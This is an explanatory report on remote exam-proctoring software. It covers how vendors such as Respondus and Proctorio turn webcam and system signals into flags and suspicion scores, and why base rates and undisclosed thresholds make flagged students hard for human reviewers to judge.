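# Opaque Exam-Proctoring Algorithms and the Limits of Human Review

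## How a remotely monitored exam leads to a cheating case

In remote proctoring, students take an exam outside the exam hall, usually at home, and are supervised through their own computers. Software records the webcam, the microphone and the screen. A person may watch live, or the software may flag moments for a person to review afterwards. The first products appeared in 2008, and demand grew sharply when the COVID-19 pandemic closed campuses. *Good Proctor or "Big Brother"?* (Coghlan, Miller and Paterson, 2020), an ethical analysis of the technology, cites a poll from that year in which 54% of educational institutions were using it.

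The software sometimes marks honest students as suspicious. Vendors respond that an educator, not the software, decides whether a student cheated. How well this protects honest students depends on who makes the decision, when they make it, and what information they have.

### Why institutions monitor, and where remote exams stand in 2026

One reason to monitor exams is to protect students who do not cheat. If others cheat unchecked, honest students are disadvantaged wherever grades are ranked, and Coghlan and colleagues add that these students must then choose between their own interests and their integrity. A degree also loses value once employers and other universities stop trusting the exams behind it. Remote exams themselves are worth protecting because they are accessible to people who live far from campus, have limited mobility or look after children during the day.

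Universities recorded more misconduct cases when exams moved online. Virginia Commonwealth University had 1,077 reports of academic misconduct in 2020-21, more than three times the previous year's total, according to Michigan Public (2021), a public broadcaster. At the University of Georgia, cases rose from 228 in autumn 2019 to more than 600 a year later. These figures count what staff noticed and reported, so the increases could reflect more cheating, closer monitoring, or both. Research on whether students cheat more online has produced mixed results.

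Generative AI has since strengthened the case for supervising exams but reduced confidence in doing so remotely. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global accountancy body, stopped selling remote sittings of its on-demand exams in November 2025 and has held its scheduled exam sessions in test centres since March 2026. It still makes exceptions for countries without a centre and for one diploma. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* cite only concern about security as technology evolves. But City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* quotes its chief executive, Helen Brand, as telling the Financial Times that cheating systems were outpacing the available safeguards and that very few high-stakes exams still allowed remote supervision.

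The Law School Admission Council, which runs the LSAT, made a similar move in August 2026. In *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, Krinsky, the council's head of operations, wrote that remote candidates had been about 40% of test takers but accounted for most of the score holds, an integrity measure that can delay results significantly. Some candidates with medical accommodations, or who live more than 180 miles or three hours from a centre, can still test remotely. Krinsky's *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle* says a human proctor will watch them in real time. Both bodies acted mainly because of cheating that remote monitoring might miss. Neither cited wrongful accusations, although the council did want fewer score holds.

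Many universities have kept remote proctoring. The University of Florida recommends it for any single assessment worth 15% or more of a course grade. Some instructors have gone further than the vendors do. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside college AI cheating wars* reports that students of one UCLA sociology professor had to set up a mirror that reflected their whole desk while the professor watched through a laptop camera.

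Cheating is also a problem in exam halls. The Korea Times' *US locks computers, China deploys AI cameras as countries battle exam cheating* (2026) describes AutoSAT, a $499 program that bypassed the lockdown software on the SAT, the US college entrance test. At least four students used it in March. At China's national college entrance exam in June, AI systems watched the rooms, picked out unusual behaviour and cut video clips for supervisors to review. The practice of having software flag behaviour for people to review is therefore spreading to in-person exams, even as some professional bodies give up on remote ones.

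### Who watches the exam

TEQSA's *Strategies for using online invigilated exams* (2022), guidance from Australia's higher-education regulator, classifies remote supervision by whether it is live or recorded and whether a human or an AI monitors the exam. These methods are often combined. For a student who may later be accused of cheating, the practical difference is who or what detects the suspicious moment first.

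In live human proctoring, a vendor employee watches the student during the exam. Meazure Learning's *Online Proctoring* (2022) describes the routine for its Live+ service. The proctor greets the student, checks the photo ID, has the student pan the camera around the room and put the phone out of reach, and then watches. The proctor intervenes if someone else enters, if the student speaks aloud or takes a break without permission, or if the student looks off screen in an exam that allows no materials. A separate team writes an incident report for the university if one is warranted. The student can at least respond immediately, while the desk and room are unchanged. Live proctoring also costs more. Oklahoma State University's *Meazure/ProctorU* lists fees from $17.64 for an exam of up to an hour to $34.17 for one of up to four hours, billed to the student.

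In recorded proctoring, the vendor's staff review the webcam and screen recordings after the exam and note suspicious events. At Meazure Learning, a separate team again writes any incident report. University of Illinois' *ProctorU* says that AI and then human proctors review the recording, and that the instructor hears of it only if they find questionable behaviour, so the instructor starts with someone else's account of what happened.

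In automated proctoring, the software flags parts of the recording and sends the flags straight to the instructor, with no review by a vendor employee. In a letter to six US senators, Proctorio (2021) called this its most popular product and said that only a small percentage of customers bought live proctoring or staff review. For most of its customers at that time, then, the first person to look at a flag also decided what to do about it.

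Some services combine automated and live proctoring. With Honorlock, another large vendor, an AI flag can bring a live proctor into the session to tell the student to put something away, according to North Dakota State University's guide *What to Know About Honorlock Proctoring This Fall*. Product descriptions can be misleading about human involvement. Oklahoma State presents Meazure's Record+ as an automated proctor, but the vendor's staff review its recordings.

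### From webcam check to appeal

Before a student starts a final exam at home, Proctorio's automated proctoring software checks her camera picture and microphone, then asks her to hold an ID card to the camera, sign an exam agreement and show the room. Her instructor chooses which of these steps to switch on. The software stores the ID image so that the instructor can compare it with the video later, but nobody at the university looks at it at this point. If the software cannot find her face, she can open a chat with one of the company's support agents, who can override it. Proctorio said the average wait for an agent in 2020 was 12.4 seconds.

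During the exam, the software records and no one watches. A student bends over a sheet of paper to work out a sum, and the camera shows little more than the top of her head. When the software has detected no face for longer than a set time, it marks the moment. The mark is called a flag, and the condition that produced it is called the trigger. Respondus Monitor also works this way. Respondus lists flags for a different person or several people in the frame, but a good part of its list concerns equipment more than conduct. The list includes a dropped internet connection, an unplugged webcam, and a student's decision to turn off the on-screen warnings about bad lighting.

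Once the student submits the exam, the software combines her flags into a session score, a number or band for the whole exam. Respondus Monitor calls this score the Review Priority. It weights the flags and shows the result as Low, Medium or High on a green-to-red bar. Proctorio calls its score the suspicion level.

The reviewer, who may be an instructor, a university staff member or a vendor employee, then examines the flagged session. An instructor using Respondus Monitor opens a class roster with a Review Priority beside each name, and can expand a student's row to see the flags, the video, a timeline with the flags in red, and thumbnail images. At the University of Michigan's nursing school, staff should review new results within 48 hours and must check every session with a High priority. The university's *Respondus Monitor Review Procedure* tells them to type "Violation" in the notes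 if they find one, or "Faculty Review" if they want a faculty member to look.

Universities give reviewers different advice about how much to watch. Chico State's *Proctorio Faculty FAQ* asks instructors to review the complete attempt and consider the exam's instructions, any approved accommodations and technical problems. Lamar University's *Reviewing Honorlock Exam Results Quickly* (2025) recommends jumping to the timestamp instead of searching through an hour of video. This is quicker, but a reviewer who watches only the flagged half-minute may miss that the student had been looking down at permitted scrap paper all along. Honorlock's priority labels range from low risk, for things like a baseball cap, to "Confirmed", which means a human has already verified the violation. An instructor who opens a session labeled "Confirmed" therefore sees another person's conclusion before seeing the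 video.

If the reviewer believes the student cheated, an accusation follows. At the University of Florida, the instructor judges the evidence and decides whether to report the student to the Dean of Students Office. British universities can involve more people. Under the University of Sussex's *Flowchart 4* (2022), which covers online exams in general, the marker takes the evidence to the module convenor, who sends a file to an investigating officer along with a report of any discussion held. The investigating officer therefore starts from a file that colleagues already thought worth pursuing. Some cases go on to a panel. Under Ontario Tech University's draft *Online Examination Proctoring Directive*, the dean orders the retrieval of all relevant data about the incident from the university's learning management system, but only once an investigation has begun.

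The case ends in a finding if the institution formally decides that the student broke the exam rules. The student can usually appeal. Rutgers University's *Academic Integrity Appeal Process* allows ten working days and accepts three grounds: the facts do not support the decision, a procedural error substantially affected the outcome, or the penalty is disproportionate. A campus committee hears the appeal. Courts occasionally intervene afterward. In 2026 a New York court annulled Adelphi University's integrity finding against a student and its refusal of the appeal, because the university had acted without a rational basis and had not substantially followed its own procedures. That dispute concerned alleged AI use, not proctoring, but in *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student*, the law firm LCW draws the general lesson that someone who had no part in the original decision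 should hear the appeal.

### Flags that are wrong

A false positive is a flag on a student who did not cheat, such as one flagged for bending over her sums when the exam allowed scratch paper. Respondus uses the term more narrowly, for cases where the detector itself fails, as when the software reports a student missing while her face is clearly visible. By that definition, flagging a student who dropped out of view to pick up a pen is a correct detection, so a vendor's figure for false positives could leave her out even though she did not cheat. A false negative is a session with cheating that the software does not flag.

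Sensitivity is the share of cheating sessions that the software flags. It differs from Respondus Monitor's Sensitivity setting, which controls how readily some flags appear and can be Strict, Standard or Relaxed. The base rate is the share of all sessions in which somebody cheated. No one observes it directly, because successful cheating leaves no record.

The share of flagged students who cheated depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all students who cheat. Suppose 1,000 students sit an exam and 50 of them cheat, a base rate of 5%. If the software has a sensitivity of 80% and also flags 10% of honest students, it flags 40 of the cheats and 95 of the 950 honest students. The reviewer then has 135 flagged sessions, and the student cheated in about 30% of them. If only ten of the 1,000 students cheat, the same software flags eight of them and 99 honest students, and the share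 falls to about 7%. In both cases most flagged students are innocent, and the reviewer alone has to tell them apart from those who cheated.

### The claim that a human decision makes the errors harmless

Vendors explicitly rely on the reviewer to judge whether a student cheated. When the senators asked Proctorio how it ensured that its monitoring was accurate for students of every skin tone, hairstyle and form of religious dress, the company first replied that the question of inaccurate determinations did not arise, because its software makes no determinations about exam integrity. On its blog, Proctorio calls the suspicion level "just a data point" for the administrator to interpret, and Respondus tells instructors that flags are not cheating.

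Having a person review flags is plainly better than failing students automatically. A flag does not affect a grade by itself, and a reviewer with access to the full recording can see that a flagged student was doing sums on paper and dismiss the flag. The error then takes a few minutes of the instructor's time and does not affect the student. The argument for review is stronger with Proctorio, which gives customers all the raw data behind its flags and lets them decide how much each kind of behaviour counts.

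But the argument holds only if someone watches the recording, can tell from it why the software flagged the session, and isn't swayed by the score or an existing opinion of the student. It also addresses only wrongly flagged students. A reviewer who opens only flagged sessions can clear an innocent student but will never find a cheat whom the software missed, which was the error that worried ACCA.

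The digital rights group EFF objects that vendors advertise software that detects cheating automatically, then respond to criticism by insisting that educators make every decision. This is a fair complaint about marketing, but cases are more useful for judging whether educators decide well. The Ontario Ombudsman's *Please remain seated* concerns a man studying for a real estate certificate whose college accused him of leaving his seat during a virtual exam and locked him out of the programme. He said he had never left his seat and that a glitch in the proctoring technology had identified him as an "imposter". The college agreed that there had been an error, but did not clear him of cheating until the Ombudsman reviewed his complaint. A single case cannot show how often colleges let an accusation stand after learning that the software was wrong.

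## How proctoring software computes flags and suspicion scores

Before an instructor sees a coloured bar beside a student's name, the software collects signals from the student's computer and runs detectors over them. It drops events that are too brief or too uncertain, weights the rest, adds them up, and turns the total into a colour or a rank. Somebody at the vendor or the university chose a number at nearly every step, and other choices could have changed the result.

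### From signals to flags

Proctoring software uses signals from video, sound, keystrokes and mouse movements, events in the browser or operating system, and the state of the internet connection. Some signals need almost no interpretation. If a student presses the keys that switch to another application, the software records the attempt. Video needs a detector, a program trained to find one kind of thing in an image, such as a face.

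In its 2021 letter to the senators, Proctorio said its software marks a possible departure from the room when its video detectors find no face, and a possible extra person when they find two faces at once. The software also marks head movement that may mean the student is reading something away from the device. Honest students do all of these things too.

A face detector usually gives each image a confidence value, and the software needs a cut-off above which it treats the face as present. It also needs a limit on how long a face can be missing before it raises a flag, because people look down, sneeze and rub their eyes. Vendors rarely publish either number. Respondus raises its "Missing from Frame" flag when the software cannot detect the student "for a period of time", but doesn't specify how long. The University of Florida's *Honorlock AI Flags and Proctor Alerts* describes Honorlock's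 "Audio Spike" flag as sound above "a certain threshold". With a long time limit, the software avoids flagging many students who are only stretching, but it also misses a student who ducks out of view to check a phone.

Respondus trains its own detectors on exam recordings. Its *Why We Do Our Own Machine Learning* explains that the models don't need to detect dogs, cars or facial expressions, so they can stay small and run on old laptops with weak connections. It also says that the false positive rate fell by 80% in a year, but it gives no starting rate, so the fall could have been from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%. An older version of the Respondus guide told instructors that false positives outnumbered true positives. The current version has dropped that sentence. The removal fits the claimed improvement but doesn't show how often flags are wrong today.

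### How hats, lamps and weak connections produce flags

Because many flags depend on finding a face, anything that hides the face can trigger them. Respondus lists baseball caps, backlighting, very low light, hands on the face and highly reflective glasses. If a student wearing a cap leans forward, the brim can cover her eyes and lower the detector's confidence below the cut-off. If she stays like that long enough, the software marks her as missing, although she has not left her chair. Pushing a laptop screen back causes a similar problem because the camera then records only the top of the face.

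Respondus has tried to prevent such flags by warning students while they can still fix the problem. *Enhanced Flagging for Respondus Monitor*, a Respondus announcement hosted by Baylor University, describes two prompts. One asks the student to tilt the camera down when the picture cuts off part of the face, and the other asks for better lighting. The lighting prompt is partly meant to help the instructor, because the detector can now find faces in rooms too dark for a person to see them well.

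Both prompts should reduce flags, but Respondus also lists the warnings as flagged events, including "Student warned about bad lighting" and "Multiple Bad Lighting Alerts". A student with one dim lamp may therefore be flagged even if the detector never lost track of her face. Respondus does not publish whether, or how much, these events count towards the score.

Poor internet connections also lead to flags. Respondus Monitor adds one flag when the connection drops and another when a slow upload speed makes it reduce the video frame rate.

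Household noise and exam format also affect flags. Oregon State University advises instructors to lower the weight on audio if noise in students' homes keeps triggering Proctorio's flags. The University of Pittsburgh's *Proctorio Support Guide (Instructor)* warns that exams with permitted resources are more likely to produce "false flags", because students look up and down at their notes, and it recommends against using Proctorio for open-book assessments. This advice is sensible, but it relies on the instructor to notice when the detector doesn't suit the exam.

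### Review Priority in Respondus Monitor

Respondus Monitor's Review Priority draws on three sources of data. The first is the webcam video, from which the software derives flags such as "Missing from Frame", "Multiple persons in Frame" and "Different person in Frame". For the last of these, the software has to compare the face in the picture with the one that started the exam. The second source is the computer and network, which supply events such as interrupted video and attempts to switch applications. The third is the student's interaction with the exam: when it started and ended, when she saved her answers, and whether she left early.

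Respondus then applies "weights and other adjustments" to assign a Review Priority of Low, Medium or High, but it does not publish the weights. McMaster University, using older wording, tells its instructors that Review Priority reflects both possible rule violations and the quality of the data captured. A High priority can therefore mean that the student may have broken a rule or that the recording is too poor to tell.

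Instructors can change part of the calculation through the Sensitivity setting:

- Standard is the default, for students who face a frontal camera and mostly look at the screen.
- Strict adds a flag for a partly missing face, which appears when portions of the face leave the picture or the camera cannot see both eyes.
- Relaxed depends less on the face and more on whether somebody is in the picture at all. Respondus recommends it for exams that allow notes, calculators or writing on paper.

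An instructor can choose the setting after the exam. Respondus presents this as an advantage in its post on these levels, and notes that scores and rankings update immediately. This helps an instructor who forgot that the exam allowed scratch paper and wants to clear pointless flags. But it also means that a student's ranking can change days after she submitted her answers.

Respondus has also changed the system several times. Florida Gulf Coast University's *Respondus Monitor Enhancements* (2023) announced a new computer vision engine along with the sensitivity levels. By April 2025, the software could flag a device in a student's hand, according to VCU's *Learning Systems Announcements* (2025). This flag is on by default, so an instructor whose maths exam permits calculators has to untick it. Respondus explains that doing so removes the flags and changes the class's scores. In February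 2026, Respondus added a second camera as a beta feature to give the instructor another view of the student (Respondus, 2026).

Some updates are less visible. In the announcement that Baylor University hosts, Respondus says that better detection lets it give flagged events more weight and tighten the rules that trigger them. Two students who behave identically in different semesters may therefore get different scores, even if their instructor changes no settings.

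### A worked example from Respondus's patent

The patent *Systems and methods for assessing data collected by automated proctoring* (Smetters, 2023) shows in much more detail how such a score can work, using example numbers for a "Review Priority Point System". Respondus applied for the patent in July 2019, with Smetters as the inventor. The patent allows for periodic changes to the numbers, so they may not match those in today's product.

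In this example, a score of 0 to 3.5 points is Low, 4 to 6.5 is Medium, and 7 or more is High. An absence of 16 to 40 seconds adds one point, and an absence of 41 to 60 seconds adds 1.5. A second face adds one point if it appears for less than 20 seconds and two if it stays longer. A student who takes a 40-minute exam over a weak internet connection and works out her answers on paper might receive the following points.

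| What the software measures | Points |
|---|---|
| It detects her face in 72% of the video | 1 |
| She faces the screen in 40% of that footage | 1 |
| She is missing four times, for 30 seconds each | 4 |
| Her connection drops once, for 45 seconds | 1 |
| The software lowers the frame rate | 0.5 |
| Total | 7.5 (High) |

With a better connection, her same conduct would fall to a Medium priority, at 6 points. It would also fall to Medium, at 6.5 points, if the exam rules allowed notes and books, because the software would then ignore how often she faced the screen. The instructor might not see the difference, since some versions of the design hide the points and show only the bar.

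A session is rated High, whatever its total, if the software detects a face in less than half of the video or if a single absence lasts more than 90 seconds. Other rules lower the total for longer exams, because students have more time to cover their faces by accident, and for sessions on an iPad, which tends to produce more false positives. A proposed rule would also lower the total for people with dark skin when the contrast in the video is poor, because face detection can fail for them.

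Smetters makes a reasonable case for these adjustments. A plain count of flags is a bad guide, because one long absence may matter more than five short ones, and five flags in ten minutes are more worrying than five in two hours. An instructor with 200 recordings also needs some way to decide where to start. But each adjustment adds another number that the vendor has to choose, and many different combinations of events could end up producing a "High" rating.

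The patent also proposes displaying a separate measure of video quality next to the risk level, which would let an instructor see at once when a High score came mainly from a bad recording. Respondus's current guide describes Review Priority as a single composite measure and lists no separate video-quality score, although instructors can see the individual flags.

### Proctorio's suspicion level

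*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, which reports a University of Twente experiment by Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, gives a good description of how Proctorio's scoring worked in 2021. It divides the measures into metrics and abnormalities.

Eight metrics described what the student did: navigating away from the exam, keystrokes, copying and pasting, resizing the browser, audio levels, head and eye movement, multiple faces, and leaving the room. Temple University's *Proctorio Best Practices and Recommended Settings* (2021) explains that the software calculates every metric for each image it captures, including metrics the instructor has not enabled. Each metric's weight determines how much it adds to the suspicion level. In the default profile that the Twente team used, keystrokes had a weight of 0 and every other metric had a weight of 1.

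Abnormalities compare the student with the rest of the class. The instructor can only switch them on or off. Four were on by default, covering the exam's duration, start time, end time and possible collusion.

The software combines the metrics and the abnormalities into a suspicion level from 0 to 100. By default, 0 to 35 is low, 36 to 59 is medium, and 60 or more is high, though customers can change these ranges. They can also change the weights after the exam, and the software then recalculates the scores.

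Besides affecting the ranking, the weights can determine whether an event is flagged or logged. Michigan's Ross School of Business tells its instructors that a weight of 0 for leaving the exam page turns off the flag, and Cal State Fullerton's *Proctorio Gradebook Overview* adds that the weight must be at least 1 for these events to appear in the incident log. An instructor who sets it to 0 may lose the log entry that would have pointed to the relevant part of the recording.

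Later documentation describes much the same design. MeasureUp, a testing company that uses Proctorio, describes adjustable weights and comparisons with the class in *How to understand the proctoring report*, with only the technical abnormalities on by default. According to Proctorio's *Where Machines Assist, Humans Decide*, however, the suspicion level is "set to zero" by default, so the software flags nobody until an administrator changes the settings. That does not match the default profile in the Twente experiment. Proctorio may have changed the default since then, or it may mean the state of the software before anyone selects a profile. Either way, instructors often start from a preset, and Michigan Ross notes that most presets give leaving the exam page a weight above 0.

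In its letter to the senators, Proctorio called its ranking "transparent and controlled by the customer". This is fair for the weights, and it is more than Respondus offers, but the weights are only one part of the calculation. Proctorio did not explain in the letter how far a student must turn her head before the movement counts, or how the software converts a number of suspicious images into points. An instructor can therefore double the weight of head movement without knowing which movements the software counts.

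### The score as a weighted sum

The common structure of these systems fits into one formula. It is a simplification, and neither company publishes its score in this form:

S = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) + (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ)

Here S is the session score. Each x is the measured amount of one behaviour, such as noise or time out of view, and each w is its weight. Each d is the amount that one unusual difference from the class adds to the score, and each a is 1 if that comparison is on and 0 if it is off. The formula leaves out the discounts and overrides in Respondus's patent and whatever Proctorio does to keep its result between 0 and 100. Other vendors use similar designs. YouTestMe, for instance, gives each metric in its "credibility score" a default weight of 1, which the customer can change.

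Once the vendor has fixed the detectors and thresholds, the recording determines the x values. The w and a values come from settings, so changing the settings can change the score substantially even if the recording stays the same.

### One recording with three scores

Bergmans and colleagues had 30 computer science students take a test under Proctorio and asked six of them to cheat. The software flagged none of the six. Some students had to restart, so there were 40 recorded attempts. The team then scored the same attempts under three profiles: the default, one that gave more weight to audio, and one that gave more weight to keystrokes and copying.

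One of the students who cheated, listed as Test02, had turned down the microphone and talked to other people over an audio call. The table gives this student's scores and the number of attempts in the whole group that reached Proctorio's default threshold for high suspicion.

| Profile | Test02's score | Test02's rank among 40 attempts | Attempts at 60 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36 | 13th | 0 |
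| Audio | 62 | 7th | 9 |
| Keystrokes | 60 | 7th | 7 |

Test02 scored one point above the low band under the default profile, but the same recording scored in the high band under the audio profile. The audio profile made two changes to the default, raising the weight on audio levels from 1 to 3 and switching on the comparison of audio levels with the rest of the class. If the simple formula held exactly, the 26 extra points would be twice the student's audio measurement plus the amount added by the comparison. The published scores do not show how much came from each.

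Test02 really had cheated by audio, but that does not show that the audio profile works. The team built the profile to expose students it already knew were cheating, and an instructor has no such knowledge. The profile also raised the score of every other attempt, by 2 to 29 points. Test30, who was not one of the six cheats, rose from 37 to 60 and so also entered the high band.

The keystroke profile did not change the audio settings and was based on a different idea of how students cheat, yet it gave Test02 almost the same score. An instructor who saw only the red 60 or the red 62 could not tell from the number which behaviour had caused it.

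The change in rank may matter more than the change in colour. Bergmans and colleagues cite advice from the technical university in Eindhoven to review the top 20% of suspicion levels by hand, which would be eight of the 40 attempts. Test02 is outside the top eight under the default profile and inside it under the other two, so whether anyone had to watch the recording would depend on the profile chosen.

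### When classmates change a student's score

Comparing students with each other can account for behavior that the exam itself requires. If a question requires everyone to look down and draw a diagram, the software will detect faces less often across the whole class during those minutes. A fixed limit would flag every student, but a comparison with the class can show that no individual student's behavior is unusual.

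The disadvantage is that a student's flag then depends partly on what other people do. Smetters suggests adding one point for each standard deviation from the average, a measure of how widely a group's values are spread. Suppose a student finishes an exam in 40 minutes. If her classmates average 60 minutes with a standard deviation of 10, she is two standard deviations faster than average and receives two points. If they average 45 minutes with the same spread, the same 40-minute finish is only half a standard deviation faster than average, and she receives none.

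The result can also change as more students finish. Cal State Fullerton says Proctorio needs more than three attempts to calculate abnormalities, and encourages instructors to use them only after everyone has completed the exam. With four or five attempts, one restless student can shift the group's average. Oregon State suggests that comparing students' surroundings may be useful in large course sections, which have enough students for a difference to be meaningful.

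Group comparisons also favour students who behave like the majority. In the Twente experiment, Bergmans and colleagues could not find any settings that put one of the cheating students in the top 20%, because that student's head and eye movements were too similar to everyone else's. In a class where most students cheat and finish early with answers from a shared chat, an honest student who works through every question could become the outlier.

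Proctorio's collusion measure involves other students even more directly. Temple University, which highly recommends it, explains that it highlights students who took the exam at the same time and on the same network. That could catch two friends sharing answers, but it could also flag two flatmates in separate rooms who use the same router, and neither can avoid the flag by behaving differently during the exam. Respondus's patent describes a related check for students who move through the questions at a suspiciously similar pace, and a match alone could be enough to rate a session High.

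### Systems that claim to understand context

The detectors described so far respond to narrow events. Some vendors now offer "agents" that they say can interpret a situation. In its April 2026 press release *How AI Proctoring Detects Cheating in High-Stakes Exams*, the proctoring company Talview says that its product Alvy "analyzes context" instead of simply flagging events, and that this helps it tell genuine behaviour from suspicious activity.

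If that is true, it would address a real weakness. A system that could detect that a student was writing on permitted paper would not need to treat her bent head as a sign that she had possibly left the room. But Talview gives no error rates to support the claim, and it does not explain what Alvy takes into account or whether that includes the exam's rules. Much of the rest of the release describes familiar features, starting with eye tracking, head position and background voices, followed by risk scores, a list of flagged incidents and priority review for high-risk sessions. Someone still has to decide how much each behaviour adds to the score and which scores count as high risk.

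Models that take in images and produce text could give the reviewer a short summary of the incident instead of a label such as "Missing from Frame". A summary might be easier to understand, and it could mention details that a label leaves out, such as the sheet of paper on the desk. It could also be harder to check. An instructor can compare a measurement such as "No face detected for 20 seconds" with the video, but "The student appeared to consult notes" already contains an interpretation, much as Honorlock's "Confirmed" label does.

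## What a reviewer cannot judge without knowing what triggered a flag

An instructor who reviews a flagged exam has to decide how much the flag raises the chance that the student cheated. To do that, the instructor needs to know what condition triggered the flag, how easily a student meets it, and how often honest students do. Vendors disclose only some of this, and without the rest even a careful instructor can reach the wrong conclusion. The kind of mistake depends on which piece is missing.

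### Four things a vendor may not disclose

A proctoring vendor can withhold the rule that triggers a flag, the thresholds and weights, the inner workings of the model, or the measured error rates. Critics often call the software opaque without distinguishing among these, though an instructor may know a lot about one and nothing about another.

The trigger rule is the condition in words, such as "no face detected". Instructors see more of the trigger rule than of anything else. Respondus' *Understanding Proctoring Results* names 19 flagged events and adds that the list isn't complete, and Proctorio's incident log has a separate message for each flag. But a label can seem to describe the student when the rule only concerns the picture. "Missing from Frame" means that the software could not detect the student for some unstated length of time. An instructor who thinks it means the student left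 her chair may ask where she went, and not believe her when she says she never moved.

Most vendors disclose thresholds and weights only in part. Proctorio's customers can set the weights but not the detectors' thresholds, and Respondus's customers can choose a sensitivity level without seeing the weights. But YouTestMe publishes its scoring formula. Vendors have some reason to keep exact thresholds private, since students could learn to stay just inside them.

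A reviewer who doesn't know what triggered a flag can easily mistake a score for a probability. According to Cal State Fullerton, Proctorio's gradebook shows the suspicion level as a percentage, so an instructor who sees a red 60% could reasonably think that the student probably cheated. But when the Twente team changed the settings profile, one student's score went from 36 to 62, though the chance that the student had cheated stayed the same.

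The number of flagged students can mislead too. Oregon State Ecampus' *Proctorio Gradebook Guidance* advises instructors who find that the software has flagged everybody to use settings that flag some students but not all, ideally leaving just a few scores to review. This is a practical way to limit the work, but an instructor who follows the advice in a class where nobody cheated will still have a few flagged students.

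Instructors can neither see nor control how a detector gets from an image to a decision, and the vendor may not fully understand it either. Klum and Smetters explain in *Algorithm Fairness and Respondus Monitor Proctoring*, a paper from Respondus itself, that newer face detectors rely on features that people often cannot interpret. This matters fairly little for face detection, because an instructor can look at the picture and see whether it contains a face. It matters more for a flag such as suspicious head movement, because the instructor has no plain fact to compare with the software's output and may assume that the software picked up something real that a person would miss.

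Instructors almost never see measurements of how often the software flags honest students and how often it flags cheats. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), a review of the field, notes that there is little peer-reviewed evidence on how well remote proctoring detects cheating. Coghlan and colleagues quote a company representative who promised "95%+ accuracy" without citing a study. Even if true, that figure would be little evidence that the software detects cheating, because in an exam where 2% of students cheat, a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 98% of them.

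Proctorio's *Setting the Record Straight* says that outside auditors have examined the company's AI since 2019 and that current and prospective partners can get the reports. But the result Proctorio highlights, "no measurable bias" in face detection, concerns differences between groups, so an instructor cannot learn from it how many honest students the software flags.

Klum and Smetters ran Respondus Monitor on 45,186 videos from a public Meta dataset, in which 3,011 paid participants answer questions on camera, and published the results. The software wrongly reported a person missing 92 times, or in about 0.2% of videos. Other researchers can download the same videos and check the labels, which is rare in this industry. But the videos don't show exams, and the participants don't do some things that students do, such as resting their heads on their hands. Klum and Smetters also did not measure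 how many real absences the software missed.

At least 73% of the software's 126 "missing" flags were wrong, even though its error rate per video was only 0.2%. People paid to talk to a camera hardly ever leave the picture, so there were very few real absences for the software to find. An instructor might misread the 0.2% as the chance that a "missing" flag is wrong.

### What a flag is worth when few students cheat

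The same thing happens with cheating. Suppose 1,000 students sit an exam, 20 of them cheat (a base rate of 2%), and the software flags 12 of those 20 (a sensitivity of 60%). The table shows how the value of a flag changes with the share of honest students the software also flags. The figures are illustrative.

| False-positive rate | Cheats flagged | Honest students flagged | Share of flagged students who cheated |
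|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | about 10 | 55% |
| 5% | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| 10% | 12 | 98 | 11% |
| 25% | 12 | 245 | 5% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a flagged student is slightly more likely than not to have cheated, but at 10%, about nine in ten flagged students are innocent. The software catches the same 12 cheats in both cases. The instructor may see the same label and coloured bar for any flagged student, and so cannot tell from the screen which row of the table applies.

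Different rows can also apply to different students in the same exam. Klum and Smetters found, for example, that face detection can work less well for people with very dark skin in dark rooms. Suppose the false-positive rate is 5% for one group of students and 25% for another, while both groups cheat equally often and the software catches cheats equally well in both. A flagged student in the first group might then have a 20% chance of having cheated, while one in the second group would have only a 5% chance. An instructor who treats the two flags alike will be too trusting of the first student or too suspicious of the second.

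Publishing an average across the two groups would not solve this. If the groups are the same size, the overall false-positive rate is 15%, and about 7.5% of all flagged students cheated. That 7.5% is too low for one group and too high for the other.

A base rate of 2% may be too low. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, cite a review of surveys in which 29.9% of students admitted cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 54.7% during it. These are percentages of students rather than exam sessions, and a student who cheated once may have taken many other exams honestly. Still, with a base rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 10%, 72% of flagged students would have cheated. Most flags may therefore be right in some exams, although most seem to have been wrong in California's October 2020 bar exam, where, according to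 EFF, further review cleared 98% of flagged candidates.

Instructors sometimes have evidence of how common cheating was in their own class. Topaz and Bahl analysed a Brown University economics course in which 59 students averaged 95.7 on a take-home midterm and 48.8 on a proctored final. The correlation between a student's two scores was 0.06. If the drop had a cause other than cheating, such as exam nerves or a harder final, the correlation should have been roughly 0.4 to 0.7. Widespread use of AI on the midterm would explain the result, but so would a final that tested quite different skills. An instructor who accepts the first explanation has reason to be more suspicious of the whole class, but cannot tell from the scores which students cheated. Topaz and Bahl say that the scores alone do not justify punishing anyone.

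### Counting the same evidence twice

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a piece of evidence is. It compares how often the evidence appears when a student has cheated with how often it appears when she hasn't:

Likelihood ratio = share of cheats flagged ÷ share of honest students flagged

With a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the ratio is 6. To use it, the reviewer multiplies the odds of cheating before the flag by the ratio:

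Odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

A base rate of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying by the ratio of 6 gives odds of 6 to 49, or a probability of 6 in 55, the 11% in the table. The ratio would be 60 if the false-positive rate were 1%, but only 2.4 if it were 25%, in which case the flag would hardly matter.

Now suppose the trigger was "looked away". The instructor opens the recording, sees the student look away, and concludes that the video confirms the flag. If the instructor treats the video as a second, equally strong piece of evidence, the odds rise by another factor of 6, to 36 to 49. The estimate rises from 11% to 42% even though the instructor has learned almost nothing new.

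The right comparison for the student in the video is with other students who have the same flag, not with students in general. Nearly all students with that flag looked away, whether they cheated or not. Suppose the recording shows 95% of flagged cheats and 90% of flagged honest students looking away, and the rest were flagged by detector error. Seeing the student look away then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, which raises the estimated probability of cheating from 10.9% to 11.4%. Watching the clip is still worthwhile because it can reveal a detector error, but if it shows that the detector worked, the instructor learns little more about whether the student cheated.

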